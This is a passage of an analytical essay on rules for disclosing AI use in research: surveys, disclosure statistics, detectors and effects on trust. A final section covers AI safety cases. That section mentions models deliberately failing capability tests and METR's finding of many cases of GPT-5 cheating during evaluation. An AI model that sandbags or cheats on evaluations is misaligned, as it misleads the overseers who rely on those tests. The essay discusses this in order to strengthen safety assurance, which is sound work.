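Human involvement made a large difference. Ratings rose by 0.49 points on average when AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely, and fell by 0.44 when the author led the work and checked it closely. A rule based on role alone would not account for these shifts, which could reverse the order of some tasks. For example, code from a loosely supervised AI would rate about 3.45, and a hypothesis that the author mostly developed would rate about 3.1.

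All these figures are averages, and Mohapatra and Pruthi found that responses varied widely in every phase of research and at every level of human involvement. An average near 3 could therefore reflect a split between respondents who would always disclose and respondents who never would.

The sample is also narrow. Of the 109 respondents, 104 worked in academia and 86 lived in India or the United States. Their average age was 27. Seventy had at most three years of research experience, and 56 had reviewed papers for less than a year. Mohapatra and Pruthi recruited them through professional networks and mailing lists, so people who already had opinions about disclosure were probably more likely to answer. The survey is a fair guide to what young computer scientists think, but editors, clinicians and historians may think differently.

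### What computer scientists disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to collect and classify 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and 64% of its 19,525 submissions had a disclosure. EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, let authors disclose AI use in the paper or in a checklist, and 40% of its 3,216 accepted papers had a disclosure.

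Authors most often disclosed uses that respondents considered less important. Among ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned code, but only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data and 1.6% translation. At EMNLP, 81.4% of disclosures mentioned editing and 2.5% mentioned synthetic data.

This mismatch is partly a product of the method. Mohapatra and Pruthi instructed their model to look for dedicated ICLR statements about preparing the manuscript and to skip mentions of AI in the methods, experiments and results. A team that generated synthetic data with a chatbot and said so in its methods section would not count towards the 2.1%. Far more authors also probably use AI for polishing than for generating data. The low figure therefore doesn't show that authors were hiding their use of synthetic data.

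The statements also lacked details that readers wanted. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures did so. Almost half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail that respondents wanted least. Fewer than half of respondents wanted the name of the model. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest this may be because the popular models are about equally capable. But models make different mistakes when they label or transcribe data, so similar capability is a poor reason to leave out the name.

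The same statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. It says that a language model polished the text and had no part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and that the authors take full responsibility. A detector classed the statement as AI-generated. It could still be true of some of the papers, but readers have little reason to believe that each team wrote it with its own work in mind. A role-based rule depends on this kind of assurance, because authors who say that AI only polished the prose are also saying that it did nothing more important.

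### Disclosed use and actual use

Medical journals allow a better comparison between the AI use authors disclose and their actual use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, counted disclosures in 25,114 submissions. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports a similar count for the JAMA Network. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open*. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran another commercial detector on submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes *Nature*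 on how many AACR authors disclosed using AI.

| Papers | Disclosed AI use | Signs of actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to JAMA Network journals | 3.3% | Not measured |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 | 5.7% | 28–76% of researchers in earlier surveys |
| Articles in *JAMA Network Open*, January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2%, counting only help with writing | 2.7% flagged by a detector, and 11.3% in the last month |
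| Submissions to AACR journals, 2024 | Under 25% of authors | 23% of abstracts flagged by a detector |

Authors clearly use AI more than they disclose, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Surveys ask whether researchers use AI at all, while journals ask about one manuscript. A researcher who polishes one paper in five with a chatbot would answer yes to the survey and could truthfully disclose nothing for the other four papers. The AACR figure is also unclear about its denominator. The 25% is presumably a share of the authors whose text the detector flagged, since it would make little sense as a share of all authors.

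Some authors may also believe they have nothing to disclose. *Author AI Disclosure*, by the researchers who studied the JAMA submissions, suggests that authors differ about which uses require disclosure. The disclosure rate for those submissions rose, though, from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025, according to Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, and the later reply puts it at up to 6%.

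The medical disclosures are mostly about wording too. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* describes the BMJ study in more detail. Of the 1,431 authors who disclosed AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing, 6.1% to generate data or other output, 3.1% to collect or analyse data, and 1.0% to write code. BMJ required authors to describe any use of AI, so a narrow search for writing help cannot explain these figures. If the disclosures were complete, AI wrote code for only 15 of 25,114 submissions, which is hard to believe for 2024, when chatbots could already write routine statistical code. Some authors probably took "AI use" to mean help with prose.

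### What detectors can and cannot show

A detector that rarely flags human writing can estimate how common AI text is across many papers. The AACR's detector flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) from before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, fewer than 30 of the 2,749 abstracts it flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. That hardly affects the estimate, but if the publisher treated every flag as proof, it would wrongly accuse more than 20 teams in one year.

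The estimate for *JAMA Network Open* is less reliable. In some months before chatbots became popular, the detector flagged as many as 2.2% of articles. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles throughout, about 70 of its 195 flags would be false. It also missed some AI use, flagging only six of the 15 articles that disclosed a language model's help with the writing. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach its 10% threshold.

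Only those six of the 195 flagged articles (3.1%) had a disclosure, but the other 189 did not necessarily break a rule. Evanko and Di Natale note that their detector could not distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI translated or edited, and many journals exempt some editing from disclosure.

As with grant applications, a detector can analyze only the prose. If an editor ran one on the reading study, it might flag the polishing and the translation, and perhaps the causal argument. It would not flag the transcripts or the filled-in scores, which could do the most damage to the findings. Comparisons of detected and disclosed use therefore cover only text, so they cannot measure how often authors conceal AI's part in their data or ideas.

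### Whether policies changed anything

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) examined 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. He and Bu also estimated the proportion of AI text in 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that it grew equally fast in journals with and without policies.

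Disclosure rules aren't meant to reduce AI use, so this isn't the failure the title suggests. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% explicitly allowed AI to help with writing and editing. A better test is whether policies made authors disclose more, and the limited evidence on that is discouraging. Among 75,172 full texts published since 2023, He and Bu found only 76 that disclosed AI writing help, about 0.1%. Two thirds of the 76 were in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so disclosure seems to have been no more common where journals asked for it.

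The true number of disclosures is probably higher than 76. He and Bu counted those in the methods and acknowledgments, but their review of policies found that many journals want disclosures in a section just before the references. They also didn't know when journals adopted their policies, so they treated a journal that introduced one in December 2024 as having had it throughout. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

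Bans may do a little more, at least for a time. When the AACR journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews fell, but it soon began to rise again.

He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach", given how unsettled the norms are. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, objected to that description in Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, and compared not disclosing to hiding a conflict of interest: "I would describe it as a lie." That fits an author who knows the rule and hides the use, but not one who reads "light editing" more broadly than the editor does. Glynn also wants publishers to remove that ambiguity.

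### What disclosure costs

Authors have some reason to be cautious about disclosing AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona summary, describes 13 experiments that the university's Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use. Students trusted a professor 16% less when the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Participants who often used AI reacted the same way.

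Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. But it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

That last finding favours honesty only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that exposure reduces trust in an author twice as much as disclosure does. An author who cares only about trust then does better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above one half. For most authors the chance must be far lower, since detectors miss a lot of AI use and a flag is weak evidence.

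In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to doubts about legitimacy. People who learn of AI use see the way the work was done as less typical, the person as less committed to it, and the result as less authentic. If this explanation is right, the part of the loss of trust that comes from AI use seeming unusual should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Doubts about commitment may last longer, because they concern the person's effort.

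Disclosure does not burden all authors equally. *Lexical Diffusion* examined 633 articles in one ophthalmology journal, 28 of which disclosed AI help with writing. Authors who disclosed were less likely to work in countries where English is the main language. This is consistent with what Hosseini and colleagues fear, that compulsory disclosure of language help exposes authors from other countries to prejudice. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding these disclosures from reviewers. Authors may also fear being judged for not using AI. Matsubara imagines a journal wondering why a paper with important data but awkward English was written without AI help.

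Other omissions are probably honest mistakes. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* describes an experiment in which people wrote and developed ideas with AI help and, a week later, often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was theirs or the AI's. Remembering is harder for an author who fills in a disclosure months after the first draft. The DAISY form has separate questions about each kind of use, and the 31 authors who tried it wrote longer and more complete statements than they had without it. They felt no less comfortable with these statements, even though they disclosed more.

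### Readers who trusted disclosed work more

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found a different result for research summaries. Their 69 participants, most with doctorates and all with some training in computing or statistics, read abstracts of machine learning papers written before ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, an edit of it by a small language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Some participants knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table gives participants' average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

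| Version of the abstract | Readers who knew | Readers who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by the authors, edited by AI | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by AI | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Readers who had to guess were right 35 times out of 98, about what they would get by chance. They focused on signs of AI, such as odd phrasing, while readers who knew the source paid more attention to whether the abstract gave any results. When readers compared all three versions and knew which was which, 55% preferred the AI-edited one.

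Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in abstracts written entirely by AI. Their estimates don't really support this, because trust in those abstracts was 0.54 with disclosure and 0.51 without it. Disclosure did raise trust in abstracts written by people, whether or not AI had edited them. Readers who knew the source trusted the AI-written version least, so there may be a penalty here too, though the sample is too small to be sure.

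Several features of the design could explain why the results look so different from Schilke and Reimann's.

- Participants who didn't know the source had to guess it, which would make almost anyone suspicious. An ordinary reader of a paper with no disclosure may never think about AI, so ordinary silence may cost less trust than it did here.
- The participants judged an abstract and the research behind it. Schilke and Reimann's participants judged a person or firm that had chosen to use AI, and someone can think less of an author without doubting the results.
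- The researchers, not the authors, supplied the information. No author was admitting to anything.
- Many of the readers belonged to a field where disclosure is becoming normal, and 39% of them strongly favoured it. Familiarity with AI can't be the whole explanation, because it made no difference in the Arizona experiments.

The two results are therefore compatible. Admitting AI use may hurt authors when readers would not otherwise have suspected it, while explaining it may help them when readers are already suspicious. If so, disclosure will harm authors less as more readers assume that any paper might contain AI text.

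### Experiments that vary what AI did

These experiments provide little evidence on whether the penalty for disclosing AI use depends on the epistemic role of AI's contribution. Akpinar and colleagues varied only how much of the wording came from AI. Schilke and Reimann's proofreading condition comes closer to testing this, but it shows only that trust fell for a minor use, not that it fell as much as for a major one.

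Research on other kinds of content has similar limits. Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, studied how clearly an advertisement explains the part AI played, which concerns the quality of the disclosure. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* gave 40 people news stories with low or high AI involvement and either no disclosure, one line or a detailed statement. Only the detailed statements reduced trust, but both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often. More checking would be welcome for a research paper, because prompting it is one purpose of disclosure, and a fall in trust is a problem only if the work deserved more trust than it got.

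None of these studies gives readers the same research paper and varies whether AI supplied the prose, the data or the hypothesis. The reading study's design would suit this experiment. Four groups could read identical papers, one with no disclosure and the others with a line saying that AI had polished the text, filled in 8% of the scores or proposed the hypothesis. If readers followed the argument from reliance, they would worry most about the filled-in scores and check the methods section. If trust fell equally in all three disclosure groups, readers would be reacting to the word "AI", and a carefully worded disclosure would help them much less than intended.

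### Consequences for a role-based rule

The survey broadly supports a role-based rule. Researchers expect disclosure for invented data and new hypotheses far more than for polishing, and many publishers already make a similar distinction. Mohapatra and Pruthi go further and turn the ratings into lists of mandatory, recommended and optional disclosures.

The disagreement is harder to accommodate. Thirteen of the 21 tasks fall in the middle, and they include code, transcription and data cleaning, where readers depend most on the producer. Authors don't agree on what matters for these tasks, so a journal would have to decide for itself and give its reasons. Glynn would rather journals drop exemptions such as "light editing" altogether, because authors can't tell where such exemptions end.

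But broad requirements haven't worked well either. BMJ asked about all AI use, and almost all the disclosures it received were about wording. Authors who mention polishing may feel they have complied and not think to mention AI help with regression code. Separate questions about data, analysis and argument would make that oversight less likely, and anyone who wanted to hide AI use would have to give a false answer instead of just not mentioning it. DAISY suggests that authors would tolerate such a form, though its results come from only 31 volunteers.

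If readers distrust any mention of AI, exempting polishing has two opposite effects. It spares many honest authors a penalty for a use that readers hardly need to know about, but it also makes each remaining disclosure more conspicuous. When most papers include a disclosure of AI editing, as at ICLR, readers can infer little about the authors from it. If only substantive uses required disclosure, the reading team's paper might be the only one in its issue with an AI statement, and the team would have more reason to decide that its filled-in scores were not substantive.

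## Uniform, role-based and verification-based rules compared

The wording of the rule determines how easily the reading team could decide that its filled-in scores were not substantive. Five rules have serious support, and they would give the team different amounts of discretion. A sixth view is that authors should report AI like any other software.

### Five rules and an alternative

The simplest rule is to disclose every use. Brazil's national research council, CNPq, adopted it in March 2026. Researchers whose work it supports must declare generative AI of any type, used in any phase of research, and name the tool and its purpose (Xexéo, 2026, *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*). *AI and authorship* applies much the same rule to journal authors and adds the version, the provider and the dates of use. Under such a rule, authors don't have to decide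 whether a use matters, a question in which they have a stake. A use that looks trivial at publication can also matter later if someone finds a fault in the model.

Resnik and Hosseini would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when someone employs AI directly with a specific goal in mind. It is substantial when AI produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on the findings, or directly affects the content of the research or publication. They give three criteria for recognising substantial use, and meeting any one of them is enough:

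- AI makes decisions that directly affect the results.
- AI generates content, data or images.
- AI analyses content, data or images.

The test of intention becomes more useful as AI spreads into ordinary tools. Resnik and colleagues point out that search engines, word processors and laboratory equipment now contain AI, and no author can list every search result that a model ranked.

In the draft global standard, Weaver and colleagues would have authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or has another substantive influence on the research or its reporting. Authors decide what is substantive by asking whether a peer in their discipline would reasonably need to know about it to understand how they did the research or to assess whether the work is reliable and valid. They should pay particular attention to expert decisions that AI shaped or made, to effects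 on meaning, interpretation or results, and to the cumulative effect of uses that each seem minor. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting generally fall below the threshold, and authors in doubt should disclose. Unlike a fixed list, this test can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a list of tasks, with disclosure mandatory for those their survey respondents rated 3.5 or above, recommended for those rated from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional for the rest. Only generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses would require disclosure. Authors can quickly look up a task without working out what "substantive" means, and the list reflects what researchers expect of one another.

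A verification rule requires authors to say what they checked. The draft standard leaves open whether to require this, although participants at a World Conference on Research Integrity session ranked verification of AI output as the greatest risk. Weaver and colleagues ask whether authors should report which risks they considered, what people reviewed, what nobody could fully check, who was responsible and whether records survive. In one of their sample statements, a named author removes biased wording from AI-generated survey questions, pilots the survey and corrects the problems before collecting data. Readers who know what a check covered and found can judge the content whether a person or an AI produced it, so the rule would not need rewriting each time AI improves.

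Some fields already have parts of a verification-based rule. Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *From policing authors to stewarding science*, note that GAMER, a reporting guideline for generative AI in medical research, includes an item on verifying content. In their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence reviews expect authors to justify their use of AI and show that the tool is methodologically sound. That checks the tool, whereas the GAMER item concerns its output.

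The case for treating AI like other software is that researchers already know how to report software. Resnik and colleagues compare an AI research agent to a statistical package or an electron microscope, and suggest describing it in the methods section with its name, model and version. They combine this rule with the test of substantial use, but a journal could adopt the rule alone. The rule would also address the worry that a separate AI statement stigmatises AI and may soon be out of date.

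### The rules applied to the reading study

The table shows what each rule would require of the reading team. The verification column gives the checks that the team might report.

| What AI did | Every use | Intentional and substantial | A peer would need to know | Task list | What the team checked | Like other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed the hypothesis | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Mandatory | Whether others had already published the idea | No |
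| Transcribed 60 interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommended | Ten transcripts against the recordings | Yes |
| Coded the interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommended | 600 passages, which two authors labelled themselves | Yes |
| Filled in 8% of the scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mandatory as synthetic data, recommended as cleaning | Nothing, because no real scores exist | Yes |
| Wrote the regression code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommended | The code, which one author tested | Perhaps only the statistical package |
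| Translated the draft | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Recommended | The claims, which a bilingual author compared | No |
| Polished the prose | Yes | No | No, unless a claim changed | Optional | The two versions, for altered claims | No |
| Wrote the causal argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommended | Rival explanations | No |

The rules mostly give the same result for the transcripts, the coding and the filled-in scores, and they differ most on the hypothesis and the causal argument. Software reporting would leave out both, because authors don't report software as a source of ideas or arguments. It would work well for a study in which AI only processed data.

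Oddly, the hypothesis is the only item the team would certainly have to disclose under the task list, though it matters little for trust. Disclosing the coding, which matters a great deal, is only recommended. The respondents' likely concern with credit partly explains this, and so does the cut-off. Hypotheses scored only 0.04 above it, so a slightly different group of respondents could have moved them into the recommended class. Mohapatra and Pruthi encourage conferences and journals to repeat the survey, and an education journal that did so might well get a different list.

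A verification statement need not mention AI. The team could say that it compared ten transcripts with the recordings and leave readers to assume that a person had typed them. Readers would know about the check but not what kind of error to expect in the other 50, so the rule should also require the statement to say who or what did the work.

### Choosing the lighter class

The test of substantial use, the peer test and the task list all depend on authors to classify their own AI use, and authors may choose the class with lighter requirements. If the reading team calls its filled-in scores "data cleaning" instead of "synthetic data", perhaps sincerely, the task list recommends disclosure but no longer requires it. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of what editors in health professions education expect, concludes that the line between what authors must disclose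 and what they may omit is blurred, and calls for more explicit rules.

Mohapatra and Pruthi partly address this with a template for disclosure statements, in which authors list the mandatory tasks for which they used AI, those for which they did not, and those that don't apply. The reading team would have to write that it did not use AI to generate synthetic data. An editor who read about the missing scores in the methods section could then question that statement, whereas if the team had simply left the task out, there would be no statement to question.

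Fixed vocabularies can also make it harder for authors to choose the lighter class. Xexéo proposes describing each document, section or paragraph on several dimensions, including how AI took part in producing the text, how people evaluated it, how much control they had and whether a record exists. A passage can then be described as AI-generated but thoroughly reviewed, or as lightly edited but hardly reviewed. Authors can't choose a lower step because there is no single scale from minor to major. But the vocabulary covers text, so it would not settle what to call the filled-in scores.

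A uniform rule doesn't remove this problem either. A team required to disclose everything must mention the scores, but it could still choose how to describe them, for example by listing them under "data preparation".

### Small uses that add up

A paper can go through dozens of small AI edits, none of which would need disclosing on its own. If each of 30 edits independently has a 2% chance of changing a claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%.

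The draft standard's cumulative clause addresses this, and Weaver and colleagues are asking researchers whether they agree with it. But the clause has no rule for adding up edits, and an author who judged 30 edits to be minor will probably judge the total to be minor too. Comparing the first draft with the final one is more reliable than remembering the edits, because the comparison includes all of them at once. No such comparison is available for analysis. If AI suggested which pupils to exclude, which outcome to emphasise and how to group the schools, the team needs a record of those choices made at the time, like the short decision record that Trattner recommends.

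### Disciplines that disagree

The same task can play different roles in different fields, as polishing does in philosophy. Resnik and Hosseini's criteria are the same for everyone, which makes them simple but too lenient for a philosopher whose argument depends on a phrase. The peer test adapts to the field but works only if peers agree. The computer scientists in the survey disagreed widely, and agreement may be harder still for a study like the reading team's, which has readers in several fields. An education researcher may regard the interview coding as interpretation, which calls for experience of classrooms, while a statistician may see it as measurement with an error rate.

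This objection counts more against a single worldwide list than against sorting by role, because the role of wording in philosophy explains the exception. Weaver and colleagues ask respondents for three examples of AI use from their field: one that needs disclosing, one that doesn't and one they are unsure about. Publishing a dozen such examples would help a journal's authors more than a longer definition of "substantive" would.

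### One agent for everything

Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives a project to a chief AI agent. Two weeks later, the agent has collected and analysed the data, with help from other agents, robots and a few people it hired, and has drafted the paper. The scientist revises the draft, approves it and tells the agent to submit it.

If the reading team worked this way, it would have to list nearly every task in the table and tick most of the draft standard's 18 categories. The list would have some value, since readers could no longer assume that anyone had read the interviews. But it wouldn't help them decide where to look first.

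It would also hide how the steps depend on one another. Suppose the agent proposes that the programme works by getting pupils to read at home. When it codes an ambiguous remark about library books, it may favour its own hypothesis, and it will later cite that coding to support its causal argument. Readers who see separate labels for idea, analysis and argument would probably take the coding for an independent test. If two researchers shared the work, the second could at least disagree with the first.

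Authors can describe these connections in a few sentences. They can say whether the agent knew the hypothesis when it coded the interviews, whether it had seen the scores before it proposed the hypothesis, and where a person made a decision. Better still, they could have a separate agent code the interviews without telling it the hypothesis, much as researchers already do with human coders.

When an AI agent carries out a study end to end, a list of what people did may be shorter and more useful than a list of what the AI did. Resnik and colleagues think people should take a substantial part in the research from early on, including at crucial decision points. If people haven't, the authors may be able to add work later, such as auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or reproducing an experiment, and can report each of these as a check. Epistemic roles remain useful for planning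 these checks, because listening to recordings will reveal a bad transcript but not a weak causal argument.

Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like the ORCID numbers that identify researchers, so that others can link a type of error to the agent across many papers. They admit that agents change with updates and fine-tuning, and that it is unclear when a changed agent counts as a new one.

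### Boilerplate and full logs

Uniform rules tend to produce statements that are true but tell readers very little. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, 2026) discusses an academic who published several articles with acknowledgments typically saying that ChatGPT had partially generated the article and the author had edited it. Readers could not tell whether the chatbot had written 1% of the text or all of it.

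*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) calls this "paper compliance", meaning that authors meet the requirement but give no one a way to check. It examines 80 recent articles from journals with disclosure policies, chosen partly because their topic, method or style suggested AI use. Only 14 had a disclosure. Eight of those were vague acknowledgments, five described the use in more detail, and one included a partial record of the process. The sample is too small and selective to show how common each type is, but the identical statement in 95 computer science submissions also suggests paper compliance. More demanding rules may not help, since an article in The Scholarly Kitchen argues that vague and excessive requirements have led people to hide their AI use.

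Supporters of fuller disclosure answer that authors should provide records. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* proposes recording the prompts and instructions, the drafts that authors changed or discarded, the model's version and settings, and the sections that AI affected. *Disclosure is not documentation* distinguishes a brief statement, which is often enough for grammar checks, from a structured record of how AI was used in the work and how people verified its output.

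Earp and colleagues oppose a requirement to submit every prompt and output. Nobody asks human co-authors to submit their emails and early drafts. Dishonest authors would leave out any mention of AI or doctor the file, while honest authors who consulted several models over months might have to assemble hundreds or thousands of pages. Reviewers are chosen for their subject knowledge and have no training in judging how much of a text came from the human in a chat. Authors would also behave differently if they expected others to read their chats. In a study of shared chatbot accounts that surveyed 245 users and interviewed 36 people, some participants avoided speculative topics or deleted their histories because others might see them.

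These arguments are good for writing but much weaker for data analysis, where a log can show how many analyses an agent tried before it found a significant one. Earp and colleagues accept this. They would require prompts and outputs when readers need them to assess the validity of the work, and make them optional otherwise. The reading team would have to submit its logs for the interview coding and the regression, but not for the polishing. This is a role-based rule, although the dispute about logs began with a demand to record everything.

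### What a verification statement can establish

Verification takes time, and Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would find a duty to document it excessive. If the reading team's interviews lasted an hour each, comparing ten transcripts with the recordings would take at least ten hours. A check that found no serious errors could still have missed some. If six of the 60 transcripts contained a serious error, a random check of ten would miss all six about 32% of the time. Checking 20 would cut that to about 8% but take twice as long. A useful statement therefore gives the sample size and how the team chose the sample.

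Readers can't easily confirm that a check took place. One of the draft's sample statements says that at least two authors reviewed all AI-generated content and verified it against primary sources, but authors could write that without doing it. They can make such claims more credible by publishing the results of the check, such as the corrected transcripts or the 600 passages they labelled by hand. Inventing those would be fabricating data, which every journal treats as misconduct. Skipping the check may also be misconduct. US rules allow a misconduct finding for reckless behaviour, and Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI in research without reviewing its output would qualify.

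*Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* reports that papers disclosing AI use do not reliably share their code or data, even when the disclosure names a tool and describes its purpose. Journals that want readers to be able to check results should separately require authors to share code and data.

The verification-based rule also does little to show who deserves credit for an idea. The team could verify that nobody had published its hypothesis before, and readers would still not learn that a chatbot had proposed it.

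### What silence means

Silence about AI is most ambiguous under rules that exempt some uses, because an honest author who used AI in an exempt way has good reason not to mention it. Earp and colleagues cite a survey of 20 bioethics journals in which only 12 of more than 1,000 papers from 2024 mentioned either using AI or not using it.

They favour a declaration in every manuscript with three options: no generative AI, AI only for copyediting text that people drafted, or substantive use, which the authors describe. This is better than a null declaration that no use met the threshold, because it distinguishes authors who used no AI from those who used it for polishing. It also reduces the worry that the reading team's paper would be the only one in its issue with an AI statement, although it would still stand out for choosing the third option.

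Some authors will choose the copyediting option when they should choose the third, but an editor could later hold that false statement against them.

### A comparison with courts

US federal courts already treat AI content differently according to what it does in a case. A lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief in a civil case is responsible for it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, because signing it certifies a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The other side can look up the cases and answer the argument. Evidence is harder to test, because nobody can cross-examine a model. When an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires reliable methods, but that rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert, for example through someone who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.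 Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would extend the same standards to such output. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that public comment closed in February 2026, and in May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to recommend action yet. The committee redrafted the rule so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would have to notify the other side. It planned further study at its next meeting, which a notice on Govly (2026) set for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The courts' lighter treatment of briefs applies only partly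 to research papers, because an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for flaws in an argument and most readers of the reading study would not.

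## Disclosure in AI-assisted safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its readers' job is to look for flaws. A nuclear operator, for example, writes one to persuade a regulator, who can refuse a licence. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write similar documents, but they mostly decide for themselves whether the argument is good enough.

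### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as that operators can shut a reactor down safely after an earthquake. The writers split it into narrower claims until they have evidence for each, such as a test or a calculation. They argue that the evidence supports the narrow claims and that these together support the broad one. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the broad claim must be about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", so "we tested it with the best available techniques" doesn't qualify. The writers must also state the conditions under which the argument holds.

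British nuclear operators, air traffic services and defence contractors write safety cases. These are a type of assurance case, which can also cover security or reliability. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) traces the practice of writing assurance cases back more than fifty years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the car industry, health care and high-rise building safety among the fields that have adopted safety cases.

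Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe.

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, started work on safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. Its researchers helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, sets the test conditions, and uses the results to support the broad claim. This is an inability argument, because the developer claims that the model can't do the dangerous thing whatever its users ask.

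### A model that can't help an attacker

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model gives no meaningful help to an amateur trying to break into the control systems of an electricity grid. The developer's staff use AI throughout.

| What AI did | Main role | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed ways an attack could unfold | Idea | Whether experts drew up their own list before seeing the AI's, and what they added |
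| Wrote the test tasks | Idea, because the tasks are part of the method | The model and prompts, how many tasks experts rejected, and whether any task could have entered the assessed model's training data |
| Ran the tests | Data | The tools and number of attempts the model had, and any runs that crashed or that staff discarded |
| Graded the transcripts | Judgement | How the grader is related to the assessed model, and how many known successes it missed |
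| Drafted the argument | Argument | What staff asked for, and who can defend each step |
| Searched for objections | Idea | Every serious objection, including those that staff dismissed, and their reasons |
| Reviewed the finished case | Judgement | What material the reviewing model had, how many reviews staff ran, and the criticisms in full |
| Polished the prose | Wording | Whether any word that states a level of risk changed |

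Ideas matter much more for trust in a safety case than in a research paper. In the reading study, the test scores could show that the chatbot's hypothesis was wrong, but nothing in a safety case tests a scenario that nobody thought of. If the AI's list leaves out an attack through a maintenance contractor's laptop, nobody writes a task for it, and the finished case looks just as complete.

How the tests were run needs more explanation than in most papers, because an inability argument depends on the model failing them. The model might fail because it lacks the skill, because the agent running the test gave it the wrong tools, or on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs of deliberate failure (*Progress Report*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also found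 many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI filled in, so that part of the evidence relied on the developer's own statements.

The grader's error rate affects how low a success rate the developer can claim. Suppose the assessed model makes 100 independent attempts and the AI grader marks them all as failures. If the grader never misses a success, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%. If the grader misses half of all successes, the limit rises to about 6%. The developer can estimate the miss rate by giving the grader transcripts of attacks that are known to have worked, and should report that rate beside the result.

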